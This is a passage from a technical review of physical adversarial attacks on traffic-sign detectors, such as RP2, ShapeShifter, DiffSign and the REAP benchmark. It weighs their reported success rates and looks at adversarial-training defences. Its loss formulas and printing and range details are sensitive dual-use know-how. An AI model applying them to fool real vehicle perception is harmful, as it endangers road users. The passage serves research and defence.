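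The team did not film a full-size printed stop sign without a pattern as a control, so the paper and ink may have contributed to the misses. They are unlikely to be the main cause, since plain paper would not make a detector detect a person in 190 frames. This omission matters more for the untargeted poster, which usually produced no label at all on the road.

The detector also gave different results for that poster indoors, where it mostly labelled it a clock but recognised it as a stop sign in four views, including two from straight ahead at 25 and 40 feet. In the car park the detector never recognised it as a stop sign, though the car must have passed both distances if it drove up to the sign. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the camera, light and background had all changed. It reports only one drive per poster, and at 24 frames per second each video lasts only 15 to 19 seconds.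 A second drive on another day might have given quite different counts.

In August 2018, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detectors*, by Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, announced a demonstration at a conference in London, where visitors could hold the posters in front of a live detector. The 361 missed frames it reports come from the car-park video, and it gives no counts from the live demonstration.

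A month later, the lead author, Shang-Tse Chen, made a stronger claim in Georgia Tech's *Erasing Stop Signs* (2018), saying that ShapeShifter had succeeded in attacking self-driving cars that use Faster R-CNN. The tests did not use a self-driving car. The ShapeShifter paper acknowledges that real systems probably don't use an off-the-shelf detector like this one, since a car has little need to recognise sports balls.

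### Compared with RP2

*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) describes RP2's mix of simulated and physical distortions as an improvement on EOT. But ShapeShifter's videos are good evidence that a poster can work on the road even when the optimisation uses no photographs of the sign. ShapeShifter also used a cruder simulation than Athalye's team did for 3D-printed objects, leaving out lighting and printer errors.

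The team used synthetic views but still had to work with real prints. In *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), the same four researchers recalled that they often had to go back and forth between computing a pattern, printing it and testing it. A single sign could take more than 30 minutes to print. They learned about physical conditions from prints that failed, whereas the RP2 team photographed the sign before computing the pattern. The published ShapeShifter posters may therefore have worked partly because of trial and error that the equation doesn't show.

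ShapeShifter's posters could also alter far more of the sign than RP2's stickers. The program could change the entire red area, and an attacker would have to cover or replace the whole sign. Eykholt and colleagues noted that their two rectangles, by contrast, left most of a real sign visible. The ShapeShifter team never tried stickers on a stop sign, so their results don't show how much of the sign must be altered to fool Faster R-CNN. They later confined a pattern to the printable area of a T-shirt. Cornelius and colleagues published a photograph in which the detector labels the wearer a bird with 98% confidence, but they give no success rate over distances and angles.

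RP2's poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 40% of outdoor frames, whereas the ShapeShifter posters nearly always hid it. The largest difference between the tests was the attacker's knowledge of the detector, since RP2's poster was computed for YOLO v2 and ShapeShifter's were computed against Faster R-CNN itself. The two teams also used different versions of Faster R-CNN, and their cameras, distances and light differed. Their detection thresholds can't explain the gap, because the 80% threshold in Eykholt's test made the sign easier to hide.

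Access to the model doesn't fully explain ShapeShifter's results either. Lu's team had the same access to their version of Faster R-CNN, which still detected their strongest printed pattern in 37% of road frames. ShapeShifter differed in its loss, random backgrounds and treatment of colour, and nobody has tested which of these mattered.

### The posters on seven other detectors

Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each high-confidence poster through seven other detectors trained on MS-COCO. This time an attack failed if the detector found a stop sign with a score of at least 30%, even if another label scored higher. The table gives the number of photographs, out of 15, in which each detector still found a stop sign. SSD is a one-stage detector, like YOLO, and R-FCN is another detector that uses region proposals. The second part of each name identifies the network that processes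 the picture first.

| Detector | Person | Sports ball | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (the target) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

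The stricter count lowers the person poster's success on its own target from 14 views to 12. This count is more relevant for a car that stops whenever it detects a stop sign, because a false "person" detection in the same place would not cancel the correct one.

On the seven other detectors, the person poster hid the sign in 45 of 105 tests (43%), the sports-ball poster in 30 (29%) and the untargeted poster in 3 (3%). The untargeted poster was never detected as a stop sign in the car park, but six of the seven detectors recognised it as one in every photograph.

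Similarity to the target detector was a poor predictor of whether the posters would fool another detector. Three versions of Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in nearly every photograph, while SSD with MobileNet-v2, a one-stage detector, missed the person poster in 13 of 15. The other SSD model was not easy to fool, even though it shared Inception-v2 with the target. The pattern probably caused the MobileNet-v2 model's misses, because that model found the untargeted poster from all 15 positions and so could detect a stop sign there.

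Chen and colleagues attributed the weak transfer to their method, since patterns computed in many small steps also tend to transfer badly between classifiers. That can't be the whole reason, because they computed all three posters this way and the person poster transferred far better than the untargeted one. The goal of the attack may also matter. A pattern designed to make one detector see a person may contain features that other detectors also use to recognize people, whereas an untargeted pattern can exploit any weakness in the detector it was computed against. The experiment had only one poster for each goal, which is too few to settle whether the goal made the difference.

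## Later designs for longer range and less conspicuous signs, 2019 to 2026

Eykholt's team had tested its hiding stickers only within about 9 metres of the sign, and ShapeShifter's posters changed most of the sign's surface. Later researchers tried to make patterns work from farther away and, more recently, to make them look harmless.

Yue Zhao and colleagues worked on range in *Seeing isn't Believing*, presented at a security conference in London in November 2019. They noted that a car at 60 km/h on a dry road needs 20 metres to brake, so a hiding attack has to work from at least that far away. They made white-box attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLO v3, both trained on MS-COCO. YOLO v3 detects small and distant objects better than YOLO v2.

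### Disturbing the features inside the detector

RP2 and ShapeShifter computed their losses from the detector's final output. Zhao's team added a loss term for the hidden layers, which turn the picture into numerical features that the last layers use to identify objects. If the pattern changes the stop sign's features in the hidden layers, the last layers have less information for recognising the sign.

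In each round, the program runs the detector on two copies of the same scene, one with a clean stop sign and one with the altered sign in the same place. In several hidden layers, it averages each feature over the area of the sign. A layer with 256 features gives 256 numbers, $v$ for the clean sign and $v'$ for the altered one. The program then minimises

$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, p + c \left(\sum |v - v'|^2\right)^{-1}$$

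where $C$ is the box confidence, $p$ is the probability of "stop sign", and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are 1, 1 and 0.1. The last term is a reciprocal, so it shrinks as the two sets of features move apart. A total difference of 0.1 adds 1 to the loss, while a difference of 0.5 adds only 0.2.

The team also found that a stop sign is harder to hide from a detector when it appears in its usual setting. Outdoors, YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in 76.6% of frames when it had no pole, but in 53% when it stood on one. Indoors, the rates were 100% without a pole and 92.4% with one. The team therefore computed its patterns on street photographs from a search engine. Where a photograph contained a stop sign, the program replaced it with the altered one at the same size and estimated angle. Otherwise, it placed the altered sign beside the road.

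Zhao's team measured what each of these changes contributed. From straight ahead at 5 to 25 metres, realistic backgrounds, the simpler change, raised the success rate on YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%, and the hidden-layer term added less, raising it to 60%. On Faster R-CNN, the backgrounds raised the rate from 43% to 67%.

For the physical tests, the team printed stickers on an office printer and attached them to a real stop sign, covering 20% to 25% of it. They filmed the sign in sun and under cloud, from straight ahead and from 30, 45 and 60 degrees to the side. The stickers computed for YOLO v3 worked better from far away, hiding the sign from the detector in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They also worked better from 60 degrees (83%) than from straight ahead (60%).

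These rates count every frame without a detection as a success. The team also filmed a clean sign and reports that YOLO v3 was not much worse at detecting it from the side, so the pattern probably caused the result at 60 degrees. But the team attributed the lower success rate at close range to the detector working better there, which suggests that ordinary misses account for part of the 89%. The success rate of up to 92.4% in the paper's abstract is the indoor figure for the sign on a pole.

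Stickers in the same red as the sign, which the team designed to be less noticeable, hid the sign from each detector in only about 30% of outdoor frames. The other designs hid it in more than 50% of frames on YOLO v3 and more than 78% on Faster R-CNN. The team suspected that the red stickers were too similar to the sign.

### A pattern within a pattern

An appearing attack has the opposite difficulty with distance, because the detector has to make out the features of a sign that isn't there. YOLO v3 searches for objects on three grids and reports an object if any one of the grids finds it. Zhao's team targeted only the finest grid, which they considered the easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. But that grid is meant for small or distant objects, and a poster looks larger at 6 metres than at 25.

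Their solution was a nested pattern, in which the whole poster works from far away and its centre works close up. The program updates the poster $X_i$ by

$$X_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\begin{cases} X_i + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(J(X_i)\big) & \text{if } S_p \le S_{\text{thres}} \\ X_i + \varepsilon\, M_{\text{center}}\, \mathrm{sign}\big(J(X_i)\big) & \text{if } S_p > S_{\text{thres}} \end{cases}$$

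Here $J$ is the gradient, $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $S_p$ is the size of the poster in the current picture, and Clip keeps the colours valid. The program changes the whole poster unless $S_p$ exceeds the threshold $S_{\text{thres}}$, in which case the mask $M_{\text{center}}$ limits the change to the middle. The posters were 60 centimetres wide. At 24 metres, a whole poster looks as wide as its central 15 centimetres do at 6 metres, so the finest grid can find a "small sign" at both distances. The updates for distant views also change the centre, so the two patterns are not fully separate.

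Under cloud, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres from every angle, and in over 80% from straight ahead at all distances up to 25 metres. In sunlight, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres, which the team attributed to reflections. Eykholt's team had tested its appearing stickers only within 3 metres, so these results were a large gain in range. It is unclear how much of the gain came from nesting, because the paper compares individual techniques only for the hiding attack.

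A passenger also filmed both kinds of print as the team drove towards and past them from 25 metres away, on a straight road and while turning left at a crossroads. The hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%. Speed made little difference to hiding on the straight road, where it succeeded in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. At 30 km/h, however, the car covers 25 metres in three seconds, so each run gives only about 90 frames.

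### Blur, resolution and the choice of boxes

Most of the detectors in these experiments could recognize only one type of traffic sign, the stop sign. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) instead trained YOLO v5 on 50 types of sign from the Chinese dataset TT100K. Their main target was a 40 km/h speed limit sign.

They extended the usual random changes of Expectation over Transformation (EOT) with blur, to imitate a shaking camera, and changes in resolution, to imitate distance. These additions address a known weakness, since Lu's team had shown in 2017 that blurring a picture removes the effect of faint patterns. The main experiments include no version without the two additions, so their contribution is unknown.

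The program also varied the size of the sign, but mostly used larger sizes because the optimiser made poor progress on small signs. The sign filled 10% to 50% of the picture's width in 80% of cases and 1% to 10% in the rest. With a 60-degree field of view, a sign 60 centimetres wide fills 10% of the picture's width at about 5 metres. Unless the team cropped its video frames, most of the simulated views were therefore much closer than the 30 metres at which testing began.

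For a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLO v5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes, most of which have nothing to do with the sign. Eykholt's loss used only the box with the highest stop-sign probability. To hide a sign, Jia's program keeps the boxes that overlap the sign's true position by more than 0.5, selects the 10 with the highest object probability $P$, and averages $1/(1-P)$ over them. A box with $P = 0.9$ adds 10 to the sum, as much as nine boxes with $P = 0.1$ combined. The optimiser therefore works mainly on the strongest box but still takes the others into account.

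The method has a separate loss for each of four goals. In the formulas, $V_z$ is the probability of label $z$, $y$ is the correct label and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants.

| Goal | Loss for one box |
|---|---|
| Hiding | $\frac{1}{1-P}$ |
| Appearing | $\frac{1}{P\,V_{y'}}$ |
| Any wrong label | $\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{1-V_y}$ |
| A chosen wrong label | $\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{V_{y'}} + \sum_{z \ne y} \frac{1}{1-V_z}$ |

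All except the appearing attack also penalise visible change. The last formula is probably misprinted. Its sum leaves out the correct label $y$, so nothing in it directly lowers that label's probability, but it includes the attacker's target label $y'$. The terms for $y'$ are then $1/V_{y'} + 1/(1-V_{y'})$. Their sum is smallest when the probability $V_{y'}$ is 0.5, so they would not push it any higher. Excluding $y'$ from the formula's sum instead of $y$ would fit the description in the text.

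### Four goals tested on YOLO v5

Jia and colleagues made their signs to the material and size specifications of real ones and filmed them with phones from up to 30 metres away and up to 60 degrees to either side. They filmed in sun, under cloud and at night, with more than 200 frames for each combination. They also filmed from a car at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The table shows the share of frames from the car in which the attack succeeded, then the results when the team tested the same signs, from straight ahead, on four other detectors trained on the same collection.

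| Goal | YOLO v5, from the car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 96.48% | 95.02% | 95.40% | 71.02% | 97.64% |
| Appearing (5 km/h limit) | 60.48% | 54.73% | 28.23% | 11.94% | 19.65% |
| Any wrong label | 90.48% | 99.78% | 100% | 52.18% | 47.8% |
| Chosen wrong label (60 km/h) | 92.87% | 58.62% | 46.38% | 2.03% | 0% |

Neither hiding attacks nor appearing attacks reliably transfer better to other detectors. Jia and colleagues found that hiding transferred best, which they explained by saying that removing a sign's features is easier than imitating those of another. In outdoor tests by Zhao's team, appearing attacks transferred better. Their hiding stickers for YOLO v3 mostly succeeded in less than 20% of frames on other detectors, while their appearing posters reached about 50% on three of them.

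Success rates varied sharply with lighting, distance and the height of the sign. At night, light reflected from the sign obscured the pattern, and the attack with a chosen label almost always failed within 10 metres. In daylight, the appearing attack almost always failed beyond 25 metres. Raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres increased the success rate for the chosen label from 3% to 57% at 25 to 30 metres, but reduced it by 45% within 10 metres.

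The 92.87% success rate from the car is hard to reconcile with these figures. With the sign mounted at a height of 1.5 metres, the attack had succeeded in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 3% at 25 to 30. Even if it always succeeded within 20 metres, a car approaching at a steady speed would record a success rate of about 76% overall. The formula excludes frames in which YOLO v5 misreads the clean sign, mostly distant ones, which may explain the gap. The sign may also have been higher in the driving test. Jia and colleagues then tried two of the four goals on a production car.

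### Patches along the edge of a sign

Zhao's and Jia's teams both wanted patterns that people would not notice, but neither team included a survey in its evaluation. Ma and colleagues later showed 121 people examples of both teams' appearing attacks, and only 12% and 14% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

One way to avoid attention is to leave the middle of the sign alone. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, changed only a thin ring along the edge, on the grounds that drivers look at the numbers and symbols in the centre. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and a second network generates a pattern for the ring from the sign's own colours and texture. It learns by minimising

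$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{colour}} + g(\Delta E)\, \lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's average score for the correct label over random changes of view and light. The other terms penalise colours and textures that do not match the surroundings, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. $\Delta E$ is the colour difference between the ring and its surroundings, on a scale designed to match human perception. The function $g$ works like a switch. With the paper's settings it is 0.0003 at a difference of 14, 0.5 at 12 and 0.9997 at 10, so the program matches the colours first and the texture afterwards. But the colour penalty stops at 12, which is within the range of 10 to 49 that the paper describes as clearly noticeable.

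Ji's team left human studies of how the signs looked for later work. They relied on measures of image similarity, including SSIM, on which identical images score 1. Their signs scored 0.929 on average, but an older attack that puts a square patch on the sign scored 0.959. The patch covers only 3.5% of the picture, and SSIM averages over the whole picture, so a small change can score well even if a person would notice it immediately.

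The targets were four classifiers, not detectors. On digital images, the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photographs to the sign. The classifier they had computed the patterns for mislabelled 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three mislabelled 43.3% to 51.7%. All four had labelled the clean prints correctly, so the patterns caused the errors.

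If a sign fills the width of the page, viewing it from 1.5 metres is equivalent to viewing a real sign 60 centimetres wide from about 4 metres, and success was already falling with distance. The ring's width is 4% of the picture's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in the classifiers' 128-by-128 input. On a sign only 30 pixels wide in a road scene, the ring would shrink to about one pixel, and these tests provide no evidence that it would still work at that size.

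### Signs made with text-to-image models

Another way to avoid suspicion is to disguise the whole sign as something else. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes advertisements and logos altered so that a recognition system classified them as traffic signs, and reports success rates above 95% in drive-by tests of the printed versions.

Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, for the same purpose. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, leaving a picture that fits a written description. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the starting noise and one of the numerical inputs that guide the model rather than adjusting the pixels directly, so the result still looks like a picture of something, such as a panda or a ghost on a sign-shaped board.

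One loss uses the detector, YOLO v5. For each box near the picture, it is $(\max(0,\, T - s))^2$, where $s$ is the score for the target sign and $T$ is the detection threshold. Once the score passes the threshold, the loss is zero and the optimiser stops raising the score. A second loss uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to keep the picture close to the description of the disguise. Without the CLIP loss, the word "STOP" often appeared in the picture. Without the detector loss, success on stop signs in simulated scenes fell to 0.9%, so a general resemblance to a sign was not enough to fool the detector.

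In a separate test, Ma's team removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign. With the text gone, only 19% of human answers identified the picture as a stop sign, but the detector still did so for 82% of the images. With the shape gone, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the detector. People rely mainly on the word, while the detector depends more on shape and colour, so an image can be disguised from people and still be detected as a stop sign.

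The team printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like those of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. YOLO v5 reported the target sign in these shares of frames:

| Target sign | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The overall rate was 83.3%, but the result for stop signs at night was weak. The attack transferred unusually well to other detectors. In sunlight from straight ahead, the stop-sign poster succeeded in 92% of frames on YOLO v5 and between 64% and 100% on six other detectors, including a transformer. Ma and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why it transferred so well. They also tried posters on two production cars, but tested emergency braking only in simulation.

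In the survey, 21% of participants thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one, so most people were not fooled as the detector was. But only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life, though that is about three times the share for Zhao's and Jia's patterns. The team deliberately didn't ask whether the pictures looked malicious, to avoid suggesting it. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many passers-by would become suspicious, and participants judged images rather than posters on a street.

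### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

| Test | Target | Distance | Angle to the side | Light | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, 2017–2018 | Classifiers | 1.5–12 m; from 76 m by car | Up to 60° | Not controlled | Up to 32 km/h |
| RP2 for detectors, 2018 | YOLO v2 | Up to 9 m | Not varied | Indoors, outdoors | About walking pace |
| ShapeShifter, 2018 | Faster R-CNN | 1.5–12 m; from 61 m by car | Up to 60° | Indoors, outdoors | 8–24 km/h |
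| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v3, Faster R-CNN | 1–25 m | Up to 60° | Indoors, sun, cloud | 6 and 30 km/h |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0–30 m | Up to 60° | Sun, cloud, night | 20–30 km/h |
| Ma and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0–30 m | Several angles | Sun, cloud, night | Not stated |
| Ji and colleagues | Classifiers | 0.5–1.5 m, A4 prints | Up to 15° | Daylight | Still photographs |

The later teams tested more lighting conditions but did not start their tests from farther away. Zhao's and Jia's papers both list ShapeShifter's range as 12 metres, the limit of its indoor photographs. They leave out its driving tests, which started 61 metres away and in which the posters nearly always hid the sign from the detector. No car in the table's tests travelled faster than 32 km/h.

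The papers also count successes differently, so the same results can produce different success rates. Suppose a detector finds a clean sign in 80 of 100 frames, and finds the altered sign in 10 of those 80 and in none of the other 20. Zhao's team would report 90%, because the detector misses the altered sign in 90 of the 100 frames. The formula from the first RP2 paper excludes the 20 frames in which the detector missed the clean sign, which gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Jia's formula for hiding counts those 20 frames as failures of the attack, which gives 70%.

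Differences in the test scene can matter even more. In Zhao's experiments, the hiding rate ranged from 53% to 100% depending on whether the sign was indoors and whether it had a pole. That range is wider than the gaps between most of the headline figures. When Ma and colleagues pasted an appearing pattern supplied by Zhao's team into digital scenes, it fooled Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, 6.7% of the time. Patterns usually do better in digital tests than in print, yet Zhao's team had reported 56.2% for a printed poster outdoors.

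## What distance, angle and light do to a patch: the REAP benchmark

A printed pattern can fool a detector only if the camera records it, and the image of a sign shrinks in proportion to its distance. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, a sign of width $W$ that faces the camera from distance $Z$ appears

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels wide. The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 76-centimetre (30-inch) stop sign and a sticker 10 centimetres wide.

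| Distance | Stop sign, straight ahead | Stop sign, 60° to the side | Sticker, straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 76 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 38 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 13 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 30 metres, each pixel averages the light from an area of the sign 3 centimetres across, so the camera loses finer detail. Many detectors then shrink the picture. Reducing a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to YOLO v2's input width of 608 leaves the stop sign 8 pixels wide and the sticker 1 pixel wide.

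Because the road fixes the distances and angles, an attacker can calculate these losses in advance and include them in Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Like total variation, EOT can favour coarse shapes, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### Light, movement and ink

If a camera collects too much light, bright areas reach the highest value a pixel can store and the differences between them disappear. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested indoors how this affects patches, which are printed patterns that cover part of an object or scene. They fixed the exposure time and made the room brighter. Once the picture was overexposed, YOLO v3 detected the household objects in the scene as well as it did without the patch. A patch pasted digitally into the picture kept working at every brightness tested.

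Coloured light produced a similar gap. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It was 0.4 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation Schack and colleagues could produce, so the digital test made the patch look much more effective than it was. The scene contained no traffic signs, and the camera used a fixed exposure time, which makes overexposure more likely than automatic exposure would.

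Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, also found that stronger light weakened printed patches, which in this case were designed to hide people. Distance weakened them too, with average precision on people rising from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres.

Shadows and glare are harder to simulate because they affect only part of a sign. A branch's shadow can darken half of a pattern, and a reflection can turn one area white. Both change the contrasts the pattern depends on.

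Motion blur depends on how the car moves. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. If the sign is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the sign's image smears by about half a pixel at 30 metres, 4 pixels at 10 metres and 17 pixels at 5 metres, where the sticker is only 20 pixels wide. If the camera rotates by 20 degrees per second, objects near the centre of the picture smear by about 3.5 pixels at any distance, which is the full width of the sticker at 30 metres.

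Printer error is the easiest of these effects to model in advance, because attackers can measure their own printer's colours, as Sharif's team did. *RED* (2024), a paper on redesigning road signs to resist attacks, describes such measurements for 22 printed colours under different lighting and at different distances and times of day. An attacker can also sample plausible amounts of blur, brightness and shadow, but can't know which a particular car will encounter or how its camera will adjust.

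### How REAP puts a patch on a real sign

Printed tests include the effects of distance, angle and light but usually cover only a few signs. Digital tests can cover thousands, but they often paste the patch onto a picture without matching the light. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the strengths of both in *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Each sign has its own geometric and lighting transformation.

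Software traces each sign's outline, matches it to a polygon or an ellipse, and picks four reference points, such as corners. It then computes the perspective transformation that maps a flat, front-facing sign onto those points. Triangles have only three corners, so the software uses a simpler transformation for them. The team checked every sign by eye and corrected the errors.

For the lighting, the software adjusts every pixel value $P$ in the patch by the same rule:

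$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If a dim sign has a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\beta$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.40. Black in the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast.

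The team checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, which showed 11 real signs in four scenes with and without a printed patch. The typical error in the pixel values was 0.110. This test compared colours and positions but did not check whether a detector responded the same way to the printed and rendered patches.

Both transformations are differentiable, so an attacker can use them to compute a patch as well as to test one.

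### Detectors, attacks and miss rates

Hingun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF and the detection transformer DINO on another large collection of traffic signs. They made white-box attacks with RP2 and DPatch. DPatch raises the detector's whole training error, including errors in its boxes and objectness scores, whereas their version of RP2 targets only the labels.

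Each attack had to produce one patch for all signs of a type, as if someone were distributing the same sticker for every stop sign. In the main version of the benchmark, which has 100 sign types, the attacker computed each patch from five photographs. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled under the DPatch attack.

| Detector | No patch | One patch, 25 × 25 cm | One patch, 25 × 51 cm | Two patches, 25 × 51 cm |
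|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |

The smallest patch raised the miss rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patch attacks on signs are less effective than researchers had believed.

REAP-S, a simpler version of the benchmark, groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size. Its success rates count only signs that the detector had recognised without a patch. The smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of these signs, and the pair of large patches on 82% to 86%. The paper's conclusion gives less than 28% for an undefended detector, which is roughly right for DINO but too low for the other two detectors.

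How surprising these rates are depends on which patch size is compared with earlier work. Hingun and colleagues compare the pair of large patches to the stickers that Eykholt's and Zhao's teams used, and at that size REAP-S also gives high success rates. But the pair covers about 37% of the 91-centimetre stop sign that REAP-S assumes, while Zhao's stickers covered 20% to 25%. A single 25 by 51 centimetre patch, which covers 19%, is a closer match and succeeded on 38% to 56% of signs in REAP-S.

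Attack success rates also depend on how researchers average the results. In an early draft, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) used RP2 against YOLO v5 and ShapeShifter's method against Faster R-CNN. When every type of sign counted equally, the smallest patch succeeded 44% of the time against YOLO v5 and 25% against Faster R-CNN. When every individual sign counted equally, the rates fell to 25% and 18%, respectively, because round signs were by far the most common and were harder to attack than average.

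### Why simple simulations were a poor guide

For comparison, the team built a simpler simulation, like those common in earlier work. It placed a clean drawing of a sign at a random position in a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees, but did not adjust the lighting. The next table shows DPatch's success rates with the 25 by 25 centimetre patch for 10 of the 11 sign types in REAP-S.

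| Type of sign | Assumed width | Faster R-CNN, simple simulation | Faster R-CNN, REAP-S | DINO, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 75 cm | 98.8% | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Triangle | 90 cm | 99.5% | 65.7% | 11.1% |
| Upside-down triangle | 122 cm | 16.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Small diamond | 60 cm | 99.9% | 89.1% | 61.0% |
| Large diamond | 92 cm | 17.0% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Square | 60 cm | 100% | 80.1% | 92.3% |
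| Small rectangle | 46 cm | 100% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
| Medium rectangle | 76 cm | 50.8% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| Large rectangle | 92 cm | 84.8% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Octagon (stop sign) | 92 cm | 97.5% | 27.7% | 2.0% |

The simple simulation overestimated attack success for every sign type, and by such different amounts that no single correction would fix the estimates. It ranked large rectangles as much easier to attack than medium ones, but the realistic test reversed that order. It also gave almost the same rate for circles and triangles, although triangles were far easier to attack in REAP-S.

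Sign size explains only some of the variation. The patch covers about 18% of the square and 9% of the octagon, but the attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded seven times as often on octagons as on upside-down triangles, which have nearly the same area. Some successes may also be harmless, because REAP-S counts it as an error when a detector labels a small diamond as a large one.

Lighting mattered more than perspective. When the team removed the lighting adjustment from REAP-S, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Replacing the full perspective change with only shifting and scaling had a much smaller effect. But the simple simulation overestimated success by 34 points on Faster R-CNN and 50 on YOLOF, so lighting probably accounts for less than half of the gap. The simulation's drawings also left out much of the variation in size, wear and visibility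 among real signs.

### Training detectors on patched signs

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data. In this case, the detector learns from pictures of signs with patches computed against its current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, J\big(\theta, R(x,\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

$R(x,\delta)$ is picture $x$ with patch $\delta$ rendered on the sign, $y$ is the correct answer, and $J$ is the detector's error. The inner step searches for the patch that maximizes this error, and the outer step changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce it. Hingun and colleagues made a separate patch for every training sign, placed it at random and improved it in five steps. To save time, they started each patch from the one used in the previous pass through the data.

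The miss rates on the 100 types of sign fell sharply for two of the three detectors:

| Detector after adversarial training | No patch | One patch, 25 × 25 cm | One patch, 25 × 51 cm | Two patches, 25 × 51 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

The smallest patch now made almost no difference to Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. In REAP-S, large patches still succeeded on 54% of signs against Faster R-CNN and 64% against YOLOF.

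The loss of accuracy on clean signs is unclear. The paper's conclusion reports a drop of about 5 percentage points in average precision, but its results for the 100 types show no such drop. Average precision without a patch went from 72.9 to 73.3 for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 for YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO. Only YOLOF missed more clean signs than before, up from 18.5% to 21.0%.

Oddly, after adversarial training DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to some of the patches. When they covered whole signs in REAP-S with a patch, DINO still recognised about a third of them. It had probably learned to rely on the signs' outlines, which are often enough to tell the 11 types apart but can't distinguish a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h one. On the 100 types, the same attack succeeded 78% of the time.

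*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test of a more recent defence, using two printed RP2 bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the defended versions in 12 of 16. All 16 cases come from the same four photographs. The researchers did not test attacks computed directly against the defended models, leaving that for later work.

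### Were the attacks strong enough?

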